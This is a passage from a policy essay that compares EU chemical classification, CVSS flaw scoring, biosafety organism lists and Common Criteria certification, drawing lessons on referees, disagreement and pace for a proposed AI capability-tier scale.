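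Recognition also spreads mistakes. *SoK* (2026), a study of how these evaluations fail, mentions serious flaws in products with high-level certificates. One of them, ROCA, let attackers work out secret keys from public ones in widely used security chips. In 2017 it forced Estonia to suspend the digital certificates on about 750,000 identity cards. A system designed to avoid second evaluations has fewer chances to catch such flaws, though a second evaluation might have missed ROCA too.

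### Wording, referees and pace

| System | Who writes the scale | Who assigns the level | Who settles conflicts | Evidence of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals in the EU | United Nations, with changes by the EU | Companies | The EU for substances on its binding list, otherwise nobody | Almost 60% of companies had multiple classifications for one substance |
| Software flaws | FIRST | Software makers, other registered organisations and the American database | Nobody | Different scores for 61% of flaws that both the database and another organisation scored |
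| Organisms | WHO, with national versions | National authorities | Each country for its own laboratories | 8 of 43 organisms in different groups on the NIH and EU lists |
| Security products | Participating governments | National bodies, based on laboratory tests | The certifying country, whose decision the others accept up to EAL2 | 45.9% of survey participants saw a lack of mutual recognition |

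The figures in the last column measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. In all four, common wording gave people a shared vocabulary without a central authority. It was enough for clear cases such as Ebola, which all three lists put in the top group. It also made disagreements visible, which allowed FIRST to find and remove a bad question. But in borderline cases, even experienced people using the same definitions gave inconsistent answers.

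The systems with a referee needed one because people had to act on classifications they couldn't check themselves. A pesticide regulator needs a single answer on whether an ingredient causes cancer. A government that buys a foreign firewall relies on a laboratory it has never visited, so members of the Common Criteria arrangement supervise their laboratories and inspect one another's certification bodies. Both referees have limited roles. The EU settles only certain hazards of certain substances, and the Common Criteria governments check the assessors without repeating every assessment.

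An AI scale could work the same way. Developers could enter their tiers in a public register that shows conflicting assessments side by side, and a referee could decide only cases where a legal duty depends on the tier. The planned Standards Authority could maintain the scale's wording, as FIRST does for software flaws, without ruling on every model.

AI differs from other fields most in how fast what is being classified changes. A chemical's toxicity stays the same while experts study it. ECHA's committee has up to 18 months to give its opinion on a harmonised classification, and the Commission must then write it into law. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February 2026, it would grow about 14-fold in 18 months. A binding tier that took that long would take effect after the developer had replaced the model.

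Security certification already has this problem on a smaller scale, because a laboratory tests one fixed version of a product while makers now update software continuously. *SoK* describes cloud services and AI components as a strain on that approach. An AI model can also become more capable with no change to its weights if someone connects it to better tools or gives it a larger token budget, so a two-year certificate would be of little use.

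People who use CVSS take about five minutes to score a flaw, but their scores often differ and no referee decides between them. A referee for AI would have only a few dozen leading models a year to consider, compared with more than 100,000 chemicals. The referee could let the developer's tier take effect at once, apply the higher tier if another qualified assessor disagreed, and make its own decision within a few weeks. Each decision would cover a named version of a model with a stated set of tools and would expire when either changed substantially.
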